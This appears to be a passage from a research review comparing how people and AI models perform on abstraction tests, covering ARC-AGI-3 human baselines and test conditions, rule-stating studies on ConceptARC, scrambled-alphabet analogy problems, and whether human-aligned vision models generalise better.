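| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

GPT-6 Astra outperformed people on 96% of levels when it used the adapter and its highest reasoning setting. ARC Prize reports that it used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. The human baseline excludes everyone who failed to finish, so a more representative human figure would increase Astra's lead.

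ARC Prize's prediction about action counts failed. It assumed that even an AI that could finish the games might need far more exploration than a person. Programs that try moves blindly still do, but the leading models tended either to misunderstand a game or to work it out, and once they worked it out, they needed about as many actions as people.

In the spring, ARC Prize treated the gap between people and AI as proof that AGI did not yet exist, but it did not treat the later result as proof of AGI. The average human tester didn't score high either, so the test requires more of an AI than most people could do in a single session.

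Smaller systems have also done well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system, built on an open model, that ran on one graphics card without internet access and scored 75.6% on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition. According to Faisal, the winning entry scored 72.6% in the final results. Developers built these systems specifically for ARC-AGI-3, whereas the human testers had never heard of it.

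Models have little left to improve on the older tests. ARC Prize lists ten models at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, slightly above the better human tester's 98%, though the two scores come from different sets of hidden puzzles. When ARC-AGI-2 launched in 2025, the best models in Chollet and colleagues' comparison had scored 3% on it.

### Unequal conditions

ARC Prize says that people and AI received identical information. That is a fair description of the screen and the instructions, but the conditions differed in other ways.

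| | People | GPT-6 Astra with the adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Their own, with no scratch pad | Earlier reasoning, condensed when it became too long |
| Tools | No code interpreter | None supplied |
| Attempts | One per game | One overall score at each of six reasoning settings |
| Limit | 20 minutes, then a stop at 30 | Five times the human baseline of actions |
| Reward | $5 for each finished game | An instruction to win |
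| Cost | About $13 per game tried, plus bonuses | About $340 per game at its best setting |

Memory made the biggest difference to AI scores. OpenAI found that the original harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again at each turn, with only brief notes. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its own model, but ARC Prize later saw the same kind of improvement when it tested GPT-6 Astra with an adapter.

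The adapter seems the fairer condition for comparing models with people. People remember what they were thinking a moment ago without writing it down, so a model that loses its reasoning faces an obstacle that no human tester faced. This is the kind of extra demand that Millière and Rathkopf want researchers to remove. ARC Prize has a reasonable case for keeping the standard harness as well, since testing models from different companies under the same conditions is useful for comparing them with each other, though not with people.

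In another test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, the model wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict where the patrols would go. The human testers had no such tools, and ARC Prize says such results reflect the model and its tools together.

Some published scores also involve extra attempts. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had Claude Opus 4.8 play each game first. If it scored below 80, Claude Fable 5 played the same game, and the researchers kept the higher score. The combined score was 99%, when the best official score on the semi-private games was 7.8%. Human players got no second attempt, and no stronger player stepped in for those who struggled. With the adapter, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% in all six settings, so the choice of setting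 hardly matters. With the standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

Part of Astra's advantage may come from people trying to save time, which the model had no need to do. Only actions that affect the game count towards the score, so a model can think for as long as it likes between moves without penalty. People had a limited session and earned money for each game they finished, however many actions it took. They could sensibly click around to see what happened, because clicking was quicker than thinking. Some testers did restart levels to find a more efficient solution, so not everyone ignored the number of actions. Researchers could check how much these conditions affected the human score by giving people unlimited time and paying them more for using fewer actions.

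People did better than Astra on cost, however, even counting the games they tried and failed. If they finished 42% of games, as they did in the public set, each finished game cost about $35 including the bonus, or about a tenth of what Astra cost. ARC Prize also estimates that the energy a person's brain uses per game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. This comparison is less useful because Astra's price covers much more than electricity. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* had called cost the efficiency measure most directly comparable between people and AI for that benchmark. By that measure, people were still well ahead on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026.

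### What a baseline should report

Reports on most tests give far less detail about their human participants than ARC's do. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined reports on 101 tests for AI models that work with both pictures and text. Only 49 included a human baseline. Of these, one stated a time limit for participants, and one gave their screen resolution. The experiments with brief glimpses of rotated objects showed that a time limit can determine whether people or machines score higher.

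*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' knowledge of chemistry and biology, has requirements that would suit puzzles equally well. Developers should state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the researchers recruited them. They should describe the test conditions, including the resources people could use, and list any differences from the AI's test. If the human statistic is neither an average nor the same measure as the AI's, they should explain why they chose it.

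ARC Prize does well on most of this. It describes the pay, the time limits and the participants, and it has released step-by-step records of every play of the public games. It also explains why it uses a median rather than the best player. Its headline comparison mainly lacks an ordinary human average, calculated with the same formula as the AI's score. OpenAI's 48% provides that average for the public games, but ARC Prize has better data on the hidden ones and could publish the average without revealing how any game works.

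### What the comparison can establish

A well-documented human score on an abstraction test can support these conclusions:

- The items are solvable. Two independent solutions are strong evidence of this, even if most people fail.
- A model does better or worse than typical volunteers under stated conditions. GPT-6 Astra with the adapter passes this test on ARC-AGI-3, since it finished nearly all the hidden games while people finished fewer than half of the easier public ones.
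- Machines have improved relative to a fixed reference point, as long as the items, the harness and the scoring stay the same.

It can't by itself establish these:

- How well people could do at their best. Volunteers who earn $5 for a game and can leave it after five minutes don't show this.
- How far a model is ahead of the best people. The limits on scores hide large leads, and a model at 100% has no room left to improve.
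- Who learns more from less. Counting actions leaves out what each side already knew.
- Whether the solver understood the game. Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while believing, wrongly, that a click teleported its character. The mistake became obvious only on the second level, which it never finished.

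## Does an equal score mean an equal grasp of the abstraction?

Two solvers with equal scores may not grasp the abstraction equally well. A solver can draw the correct grid by following a rule the designer never had in mind, or find the intended rule and then draw the grid wrong. Asking for the rule as well as the answer can help tell these cases apart. When Beger and colleagues did this, the best AI model they tested got slightly more puzzles right than people did, but its correct answers came with unintended or wrong rules much more often. It is harder to establish whether a solver that uses a different rule will do worse on new problems.

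### One puzzle, three models

Beger and colleagues used ConceptARC, a set of ARC-style puzzles that Mitchell and two colleagues had built around 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Each concept has ten puzzles with three test grids each, for 480 test grids in total. The designers meant the puzzles to be easier for people than those in the original ARC.

The models were OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all from 2025. Each had one attempt at every test grid and had to state its rule along with its answer. The models received each grid either as a picture or as rows of digits, with a digit for each colour (1 for blue, 2 for red and so on). The human results came from an earlier study in which people recruited online saw pictures, drew their answers and described their rules.

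The "remove the top and bottom shapes" puzzle is one of the 480. On the text version, Claude stated the intended rule. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes from smallest to largest, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. o3's rule was to remove every shape of the smallest size.

The imaginary version of this puzzle from the start of the report shows how such rules can arise. Suppose every bar has three cells, every cross five and every square nine. From top to bottom, the test grid has a grey square, a brown bar, a magenta bar, a cyan bar and an orange square. The table lists the shapes each rule would keep.

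| | Intended rule | Gemini's rule | o3's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | Blue square | Blue square | Blue square, green cross |
| Second demonstration | Yellow cross, red square | Yellow cross, red square | Yellow cross, red square |
| Test grid | Brown, magenta and cyan bars | Grey square, brown bar, orange square | Grey square, orange square |

o3's rule contradicts the first demonstration, so it is simply wrong. Gemini's rule fits both demonstrations and fails only on the test grid. There the three bars tie for size, and the brown one survives because its code is 9, while magenta is 6 and cyan is 8. Someone looking at the colours could not have used this rule, since brown isn't "more" than magenta.

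Beger and colleagues graded the real rules in the same way. They called a rule "correct-intended" if it captured the designers' idea, "correct-unintended" if it fitted the demonstrations in some other way, and "incorrect" if it didn't fit them. Gemini's rule was correct-unintended, although its answer was wrong.

An unintended rule can also give the right answer. In another puzzle, the solver has to return the colour in the middle of the grid. Claude found the colours that appeared least often, put their code numbers in order and returned the second smallest, which happened to be the right one.

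### Right answers from other rules

The table shows results for the text version when the models could write and run Python code. The last three columns break down each solver's correct answers.

| | Correct answers | Intended rule | Unintended or wrong rule | Unclear or missing rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 27.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 27.6% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 18.6% | 1.1% |
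| People (images) | 73% | 74.0% | 7.3% | 18.8% |

o3 did best without Python, at 77.1%, but then about 32% of its correct answers had an unintended or wrong rule. Claude's score depended partly on how it laid out its answers. Without Python it scored 60.2%, which would have been 72.5% if Beger and colleagues had accepted correct grids in the wrong format.

Many of the unintended rules relied on a feature that happened to correlate with the right answer. In one puzzle, the solver has to find the bottom shape in a pile of overlapping shapes. Claude picked the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This often works because the shapes on top hide part of the one below, but it would fail if the bottom shape were solid and mostly uncovered and a shape above it were spindly.

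People's rules more often used words such as "shape", "line" and "square", while the models' rules more often used "cell", "row" and "value". Beger and colleagues see this as a sign that the models rely less on the idea of an object. The difference may also reflect the input, since rows of digits are naturally described in terms of rows and values.

### Right rules, wrong answers

The models scored far lower on images. Without Python, none got more than 7% of the grids right. With Python, o3 got 29.2% right, probably because it could use image-processing software, but the other two hardly improved.

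The models were much better at stating the intended rule than at producing the correct grid. With Python, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the grids, Claude for 14.4% (against 6.9% correct answers) and Gemini for 23.5% (against 5.8%), so Gemini evidently had the right idea about four times as often as it answered correctly. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or put a shape slightly out of place, and one wrong cell loses all credit.

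So within a single study, scores overstated how often models had found the intended rule on text and understated it on images. A person who worked out the rule and then miscounted the columns would also lose all credit, but people had an editing tool and could see what they were drawing.

### How far the comparison with people holds

The difference between o3's 27% and the human 7% is the study's most striking result, but it depends on what people meant by the 19% of their rules that nobody could classify. If all of those rules were unintended or wrong, the human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is very unlikely, and the figure is 9% among the human rules that could be classified. Still, the true gap could be much smaller than 20 points.

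The earlier study also didn't keep people's rules when their answers were wrong. For o3, 52% of wrong answers came with an unintended rule that fitted the demonstrations. People's wrong answers may often come from such rules too, since many participants in Ahn and colleagues' experiments drew the same few wrong grids.

People and models also had different inputs. People given rows of digits might have noticed patterns in the numbers, but nobody has checked. Beger and colleagues reply that they are testing the claim that high scores on text show human-like abstraction, so it doesn't matter what people would do with digits. That is a fair answer to anyone who makes that claim, but without testing people on digits, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the solver and how much from the format.

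A model's rule for a given puzzle also varied between runs. Beger and colleagues ran 48 of the test grids three times, and each model's rule fell into the same category all three times in only 54% to 56% of cases. Across all the text runs, at least one of the three models stated the intended rule for 454 of the 480 grids, and at least one person did for 476. Together, the models could therefore state nearly all of the intended rules, but they didn't do so reliably.

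Classifying the rules took judgement, though four team members who worked separately on a sample agreed about 85% of the time. A bigger worry is that a model may not have used its stated rule to get its answer. In more than 90% of cases, the rule matched the grid the model drew, whether or not the grid was correct. This makes it unlikely that the rules were unrelated to the answers, but a model could still describe a different method from the one it used. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell calls stated rules "only a first approximation" to an explanation.

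Finally, the three models are old, and Beger and colleagues did not repeat the study on the later models that scored above 95% on ARC-AGI-2. Nobody knows whether those higher-scoring models use the intended rules more often.

### Replacing the digits

Beger and colleagues ran a small test on a newer model, GPT-5.2, using the public evaluation puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. They replaced the ten digits with symbols, such as ! for 0, ? for 1 and & for 2. The digits stand for arbitrary colours, so the swap shouldn't affect a solver that has understood the puzzle.

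| | Digits (two runs) | Symbols (two runs) |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2%, 80.8% | 63.2%, 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5%, 23.5% | 16.8%, 13.5% |

The model lost about 14 points on the first test and 8 on the second, ARC-AGI-2, where 8 points was roughly a third of its score. Beger and colleagues conclude that training on ARC puzzles had tuned the model to the usual digits, and suggest that it may also have been using numerical shortcuts.

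The score may also have fallen because symbols are harder for the model to read, since a row of punctuation marks may split into less convenient tokens than a row of digits. A simple control would be to keep the digits but shuffle the colours they stand for, so that 1 means green in one puzzle and brown in the next. If the score still fell, unfamiliar characters couldn't be the reason. Even with symbols in place of digits, GPT-5.2 solved most of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, so shortcuts that need the usual digits can't account for most of its success.

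### Evidence that doesn't rely on explanations

*Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition* (Pinier, Acuña Vargas and colleagues, 2025) compared people with language models without asking either to state a rule. Twenty-five people were given rows of icons that followed patterns such as ABCDDCBA, and eight open models were given the same rows with words in place of the icons. People averaged 82.7%, and the three largest models scored between 75% and 82%.

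Similar scores didn't always mean that the same patterns were hard. Two of the three large models found roughly the same patterns difficult as people did, with a correlation of 0.75, but the correlation for the third, Llama-3.3-70B, was only 0.42. Phi-4, a much weaker model that got 32% right, had a correlation of 0.78. These correlations are rough because there were only eight patterns, but they do show that a model can be accurate without being human-like, and vice versa.

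Pinier and colleagues also recorded people's brain activity as their eyes moved along the row. Pairs of patterns that the models represented similarly tended to produce similar activity at the front of the brain. The average correlation was 0.61, compared with 0.02 for recordings made while people rested before each trial. People and models therefore seem to organise these patterns in partly similar ways, but as Pinier and colleagues say, this doesn't establish that they reason by the same method.

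*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), which looks only inside the models, concludes that their reasoning depends on symbolic mechanisms that emerge in them. If so, a model that gives an odd rule for one puzzle may still have a means of handling abstractions.

### Letter strings and scrambled alphabets

A similar argument has been going on since 2023 about a simpler kind of puzzle. If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m, because they replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet.

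In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave problems like this to GPT-3 and 57 students. The problems used six kinds of change, including adding the next letter, removing a repeated letter and sorting letters into order. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) reports that GPT-3 beat the students' average on most types of problem. GPT-3 also did well on number grids and on matching stories with the same plot. Webb and his colleagues concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged in the model. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (de Varda, Saponaro and Marelli, 2025) later confirmed the number-grid results with a different model.

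Critics suspected that GPT-3 was relying on similar examples in its training data. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, tested this with a made-up alphabet that began x y l k w b f z t n j r q a. In some problems, a letter was replaced by the one two places after it, instead of the next one. For example, x y l k becomes x y l b, because b comes two places after k. By the same rule, t n j r becomes t n j a.

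GPT-3 got fewer than 10% right on four of the six kinds of change, while 121 students continued to do well. Its accuracy held up only on removing a repeated letter and on sorting, neither of which requires finding a new letter in the alphabet.

Lewis and Mitchell varied the alphabet more gradually, by moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, and also tried "alphabets" of symbols. On the simplest problems, people were about equally accurate with every alphabet, while the GPT models' accuracy fell. Across all the alphabets, people got 75% right and GPT-4 got 45%.

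People coped well with a strange alphabet but poorly when they had to adapt the rule further, and their advantage over GPT-4 was much smaller on these harder problems. When the new string also differed in some other way, for example by running backwards, people's accuracy fell to 36% and GPT-4's to 27%. With three such differences, the scores were 26% and 20%.

### Was counting the obstacle?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu offered another explanation in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2025). To use a scrambled alphabet, a solver has to work out each letter's position, and language models of the time were bad at counting. When asked how far apart two letters were in the scrambled alphabet, GPT-4 was right only 10.8% of the time.

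They then tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. It used code to look up the letters' positions, without being told to, and did about as well as people. When they told it not to use code, it scored 22.5%, nearly the same as ordinary GPT-4's 21.7%. Letting GPT-4 reason in words before it answered helped, but not enough to match people.

This is good evidence that counting caused most of the failures on these problems. It is fair to set counting aside under Millière and Rathkopf's conditions, because it lowered the score and is a separate skill from seeing an analogy.

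But besides counting, the code replaced the letters with their positions, so GPT-4 could work with a change from 12, 13, 14, 15 to 12, 13, 14, 17. That is a much more familiar problem than one about q, a, h and v. Webb and colleagues accept this and reply that people also solve strange problems by turning them into familiar ones. They have a point, since nobody told GPT-4 to convert the letters. Still, the result shows that GPT-4 could turn the problem into a familiar one, not that it could reason equally well without doing so.

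The model's mistakes were also fairly similar to people's. Suppose the example changes x k l y w to x y l k w. The intended rule is to sort the letters into the order of the made-up alphabet, but swapping the second and fourth letters gives the same result. For h r q a j, sorting gives j r q a h and swapping gives h a q r j, but only the sorted answer counts as correct. In the published results, 38% of GPT-4's errors followed a valid alternative rule of this kind, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's earlier work.

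Counting doesn't explain everything. Lewis and Mitchell also used three-by-three grids of numbers with one entry missing. When they moved the gap from its original place at the bottom right, people's accuracy went from 72% to 77%, while GPT-4's fell from 81% to 48%. The new problems used the same kinds of numbers and rules, so they required no more counting. GPT-4 could also say where the gap was in all nine positions of a sample grid. On the story problems, GPT-4 matched 16 of 18 stories correctly when the right answer came first, but only 11 when it came second.

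The models had to answer these problems immediately, without working through them in writing. More time to reason might have removed the difficulty, as it does for many people. But moving a gap shouldn't matter much to a solver that has understood the pattern, and the critics have had no equally direct reply on this point.

### Newer models and the same alphabet

In November 2026, Long, Xu and Parhi gave each of five more recent models 1,200 scrambled-alphabet problems (*Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*). The human figure comes from Webb and colleagues' participants.

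| | One-letter steps | Two-letter steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (high effort) | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |
| People | – | 51.5% |

Four of the five models scored above the human average on the harder set, so the old failures were not a permanent limit of language models. Long and colleagues mention no code tool. If the models had none, GPT-5.4 must have tracked the letters' positions in its own reasoning.

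The test used only one scrambled alphabet, and the problems appear to have been public since Hodel and West's study. The models may therefore have seen them in training, though if so, it's odd that some still did badly. Webb and colleagues checked for this with GPT-4, and they report in a preprint of their reply with the same title (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2024) that it did about as well on a second alphabet they had just made up. Nobody has published the same check for GPT-5.4.

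Some of the low scores may also understate the models' grasp of the abstraction. On two-letter problems that required replacing an out-of-place letter, Qwen3.8-27B got 3% right and GLM-5.3 got 7%. Valid alternative rules are most common on this type of problem, and in the 2024 preprint, all ten of GPT-4's errors on such problems followed one. Long and colleagues gave credit only for the intended answer, so their results don't show how many of the errors were reasonable.

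*Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can* (2026) concludes that the models it tested still struggle to transfer analogies to unfamiliar domains as robustly as people do. GPT-5.4's near-perfect scores are compatible with this, because they come from only one alphabet and six kinds of change.

### Dropping a rule that has stopped working

Unlike these puzzles, the card-sorting test requires solvers to drop a rule they have been using. *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* reports that AI models have matched people on this test.

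Reports from practical work are less favourable. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to write a small web program for practising checkmate in one move. The models could write the program but couldn't reliably produce legal chess positions. In one illegal position, it was White's turn to move while Black was in check.

The researchers then worked with Claude Code, a programming tool built on Claude, and repeatedly told it what was wrong. It kept writing positions by hand and getting them wrong, even though the program already included a chess library it could have used to check each one. Mineault and colleagues call this perseveration, the term psychologists use for the same kind of error on the card test.

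Both findings can be true. The card test has only three possible rules and gives feedback after every card, so a solver that drops a failing rule will soon find the correct one. In the chess task, the solver has no list of alternatives and must notice that its whole approach is failing, then think of another. Success on the card test is therefore weak evidence that an AI agent will change course when its plan isn't working.

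The chess example is weak evidence too. It involves one task and models from 2025, and the researchers don't say how many sessions they tried. They also had no human group for comparison, though people persist with bad plans too. Mineault and colleagues cite ARC as further evidence that models struggle with new rules, but that argument is out of date now that GPT-6.2 has scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. A better comparison would give people and AI agents the same practical tasks, in which the obvious approach fails, and count how many times each tries it again after being told it doesn't work.

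### Does a different rule generalise worse?

Beger and colleagues' published percentages allow a rough test. Intended and unintended rules both fit the demonstrations, but the test grid is a new case. On the text version with Python, the models did much better on the test grid when they had stated the intended rule.

| | Correct after an intended rule | Correct after an unintended rule |
|---|---|---|
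| o3 | 264 of 275 (96%) | 76 of 137 (55%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 210 of 221 (95%) | 57 of 105 (54%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 212 of 276 (77%) | 25 of 70 (36%) |

Part of this difference is built into the test. The designers' rule determines the correct answer, so an answer from any other rule is marked wrong if it differs. In the imaginary puzzle, "Remove the two smallest shapes" is a reasonable reading of the two demonstrations, but it is wrong because the designer meant something else. Puzzle difficulty may also contribute, since a hard puzzle could lead to both an odd rule and a wrong answer.

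The designers' intention is a reasonable standard for an AI that works with people. Someone who shows a robot two examples of clearing a shelf wants it to continue as a person would expect. But to judge whether a model has a worse grasp of the world, we need a reason to prefer the intended rule other than that people chose it.

There is such a reason for rules that use colour numbers, because their answers change if someone renumbers the colours, even though the puzzle stays the same. Other rules need a closer look. For a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini's rule was to delete any magenta cell that touched a black area connected to the edge of the grid. Checking whether an area reaches the edge is a good way to define "outside". But if the aim is to delete whole shapes, the rule fails on a solid block of magenta, because it removes the rim and leaves the middle.

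How well a solver generalises with an unintended rule depends on how often that rule disagrees with the intended one in the situations the solver will meet. To test this, researchers could take each puzzle for which a solver stated an unintended rule and make two sets of new test grids. The two rules would give the same answer on the first set and different answers on the second, where researchers would renumber the colours, resize the shapes or move them to make the rules disagree. The solver would have to answer all the grids in a single session, since its rule may change from one run to the next.

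Its stated rule would be a good guide to its limits if it did well on the first set and badly on the second, but a poor description of what it could do if it did equally well on both. People should take the same test, some with colours and some with digits, to show whether the format leads a solver to the unintended rule.

To tell a preference from an inability, the researchers could also wait until the solver had committed to a rule, then add a demonstration that the rule couldn't explain. For the letter puzzle, this could be an example in which sorting and swapping give different results. If the solver then switched to sorting, it must have had the idea available all along, and its first answer was only a different guess. If it kept swapping, or added an exception to its rule for the new example, it would have failed to generalise in a way that matters whoever designed the puzzle. This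 would also test flexibility as psychologists use the term.

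## Do machines generalise better when they are made more like people?

When researchers adjusted vision models to judge similarity more like people do, most of the models handled new cases better. But only a small part of the best-documented improvement came from the human judgements, and many other models have become more accurate while becoming less like people.

Someone who wants AI to be more human-like may be making any of three claims, which need different evidence:

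- Human-likeness *causes* better generalisation. To test this, researchers have to make a model more human-like, keep everything else the same and see whether it does better on new cases.
- Human-likeness *accompanies* better generalisation. A comparison of many existing models can show this, even if both have some other cause.
- Human-likeness is *wanted for other reasons*, for example because users can predict what a human-like system will do. This could be true even if such a system generalised no better.

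### A lesson from shape and texture

Older image networks relied heavily on surface texture, whereas people rely more on shape. Some researchers trained networks on photographs restyled to look like paintings. These networks relied more on shape and also coped better with noise and blur, which made it seem, perhaps wrongly, that attending to shape had made them more robust.

*Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) challenged this. Of the training methods it compared, only restyling the pictures made networks considerably better at handling damage such as blur. The improvement may have come from the greater variety of pictures, with attention to shape as a by-product. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) found that networks with a stronger preference for shape usually did better on changes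 of style but worse on noise. The small networks that learned to recognise fragmented outlines came to rely more on shape but got slightly worse at recognising ordinary photographs.

### Choosing the odd one out

*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) used a task from psychology in which a person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the other two. Shown a lizard, a dog and a fern, most people would presumably pick the fern. One model in the study treated lizards as similar to some plants because of their texture, colour or background, so it might pick the dog.

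A vision model turns each picture into a list of numbers, and researchers calculate how similar two pictures are from their lists. The probability that the model treats pictures a and b as the matching pair is

P(a, b) = exp(S_ab) ÷ [exp(S_ab) + exp(S_ac) + exp(S_bc)]

where S is the similarity of two pictures. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the lizard and fern have a similarity of 2 and the other two pairs have a similarity of 0. The model then has a probability of e² ÷ (e² + 1 + 1), or about 79%, of picking the dog as the odd one out.

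People had already made 4.7 million such choices, but about only 1,854 pictures. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore passed the judgements to the models in stages:

1. They adjusted a "teacher" model, SigLIP, by applying the same linear transformation to every picture's list of numbers. They chose the transformation to match people's choices, including how uncertain people were. The teacher's agreement with people rose from 44% to 62%. Guessing would give 33%, and because people disagree with one another, the practical limit is about 67%.
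2. The adjusted teacher judged 10 million sets of three photographs from ImageNet. In each set, two photographs came from a group that the teacher considered similar and one came from a different group.
3. Several "student" models learned to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. A penalty discouraged them from moving too far from their original settings, so that they would keep most of what they already knew.

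The student models were then tested on tasks unrelated to picking the odd one out. In one-shot learning, a model is given one labelled example of each category, such as one photograph of each breed of cat or dog, and has to classify the rest. The adjusted models did better than the originals in 32 of 40 comparisons, and in one case accuracy rose 2.7-fold. They also did better on BREEDS, a set of tests in which a model might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and then have to recognise poodles. On ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

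The models had become more human-like. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compared nine of the adjusted models with their originals and found that average agreement with people's odd-one-out choices rose from 48% to 58%. The adjusted models also better predicted activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a brain region that helps recognise objects.

### How much came from people

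The students had learned from a strong model as well as from people, so either could explain their improvement. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) had posted a longer version of the study, under the same title, with an experiment that separates the two. They repeated the procedure with a teacher they had not adjusted to match people, and its students still got most of the improvement in one-shot learning. Adding the human judgements gave a better result in 80 of 110 combinations of model and test, and the extra gain was small but statistically significant.

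This is the best evidence that human-likeness can cause better generalisation, because the two groups of students differed only in whether their teacher had learned from people. But it also shows that much of the gain did not come from human judgements. The comparison covered only one-shot learning, so it is less clear how much human judgements contributed to the gains on BREEDS and ImageNet-A. The teacher itself improved on BREEDS after training on its own adjusted judgements. Learning from a stronger model can't explain that improvement, but the way the researchers grouped the pictures might.

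The benefits also varied with the kind of test. On blurred, noisy and other damaged pictures, accuracy rose by 1.8 points on average, but the SigLIP students got slightly worse. A newer model, SigLIP2, still gained in most tests of one-shot learning and on BREEDS, but gained nothing or lost accuracy on altered versions of ImageNet. It was already better before the method was applied, so the method may help current models less. Larger models don't necessarily benefit less, though. With ten examples per category, the smallest of three otherwise similar models gained 2.4 points and the largest gained 8.3.

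Giving a model more human data can make it worse. When the researchers trained students directly on the 4.7 million human choices, one-shot accuracy on ImageNet nearly always fell below its starting level. The students had evidently overfitted to those 1,854 pictures. *Beginning with You* (2025) describes better results from Sundaram and colleagues, who trained models directly on people's similarity judgements. This improved counting, finding particular objects and separating objects from their backgrounds, with little loss elsewhere. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that such training helps a model find similar pictures but may make it worse at telling categories apart.

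### Why an unhuman model might learn well

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, proposed a theory that predicts a U-shaped relationship, in which both very human-like and very unhuman models learn well from few examples, while those in between do badly.

Suppose Alice can see a new animal and Bob can't. She tells him where it belongs among animals they both know by answering questions such as "Is it more like a dog than a fish?" Bob interprets her answers using his own sense of which animals are alike. If he and Alice agree on every comparison, he can rely on every answer. If they agree only half the time, her answers are no more useful than coin tosses. But if they always disagree, he can reverse each answer and learn as quickly as if they always agreed.

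In the theory, Alice is the person supplying labels and Bob is the model. If they disagree on a share ε of comparisons, the useful information in each answer, in bits, is

C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

The number of answers Bob needs is proportional to 1 ÷ C.

| Comparisons on which they disagree | Useful information per answer | Answers needed per useful bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% or 100% | 1 bit | 1 |
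| 10% or 90% | 0.53 bits | 1.9 |
| 30% or 70% | 0.12 bits | 8.4 |
| 50% | None | No number is enough |

Sucholutsky and Griffiths looked for this pattern in 491 vision models, using more than 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people. By one measure of similarity, the five most human-like models averaged 60% accuracy on ImageNet-A, the five least human-like 31%, and the five closest to average human-likeness 10%. Few-shot learning also followed a U-shape. Human-likeness predicted about 20% of the variation in one-shot learning on photographs of everyday objects, but less on pictures of clothes and much less on handwritten digits.

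These models are old now, and the results fit the theory less closely than they seem to. The theory predicts that an unhuman model learns well if it disagrees with people on *most* comparisons, in a way it can reverse. In the experiment, "unhuman" meant less human-like than the average model. Such a model might still agree with people on more than half of the comparisons, in which case the theory would predict that it learns worse than the average model. BEiT models, for instance, were very unhuman and learned well from few examples. They had trained by filling in missing parts of pictures, which may explain their success more simply than reversed answers do.

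Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that human-likeness is often "a sufficient, but not necessary, condition" for learning from limited data. The word "sufficient" suggests a cause, but they compared existing models, which can show only a correlation. They controlled for accuracy on ImageNet, but the models differed in other ways. For instance, models that had learned by copying another model tended to be both more human-like and better at few-shot learning. Copying another model also accounted for most of the gain in Muttenthaler and colleagues' experiment.

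They also point out that the theory assumes a task people understand. A model that predicts how proteins fold should match the laws of physics, and people's sense of which proteins look alike would help little.

### More accurate, less like people

Other comparisons found that models became less human-like as they improved. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) used a game in which players revealed the parts of a picture they thought would help a partner recognise it. People tended to reveal animals' faces or the working part of a tool, such as the blade of a spade. The researchers compared these choices with the pixels that most affected each of 84 networks' answers.

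The most human-like network scored 38% for human-likeness, where 100% is the level of agreement between groups of people. The most accurate network, ConvNext, recognised 85.8% of ordinary photographs but scored only 22%. BagNet33, an older network with 63% accuracy, was just as human-like as ConvNext. Half of the networks matched people no better than the average of all the human maps did, and that average mostly highlighted the middle of the picture.

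People may not know which parts of a picture they actually use. Fel and colleagues therefore also showed 199 people pictures in which only some of the important parts were visible, and gave them about half a second to decide whether each showed an animal. Again, more accurate networks were less like people.

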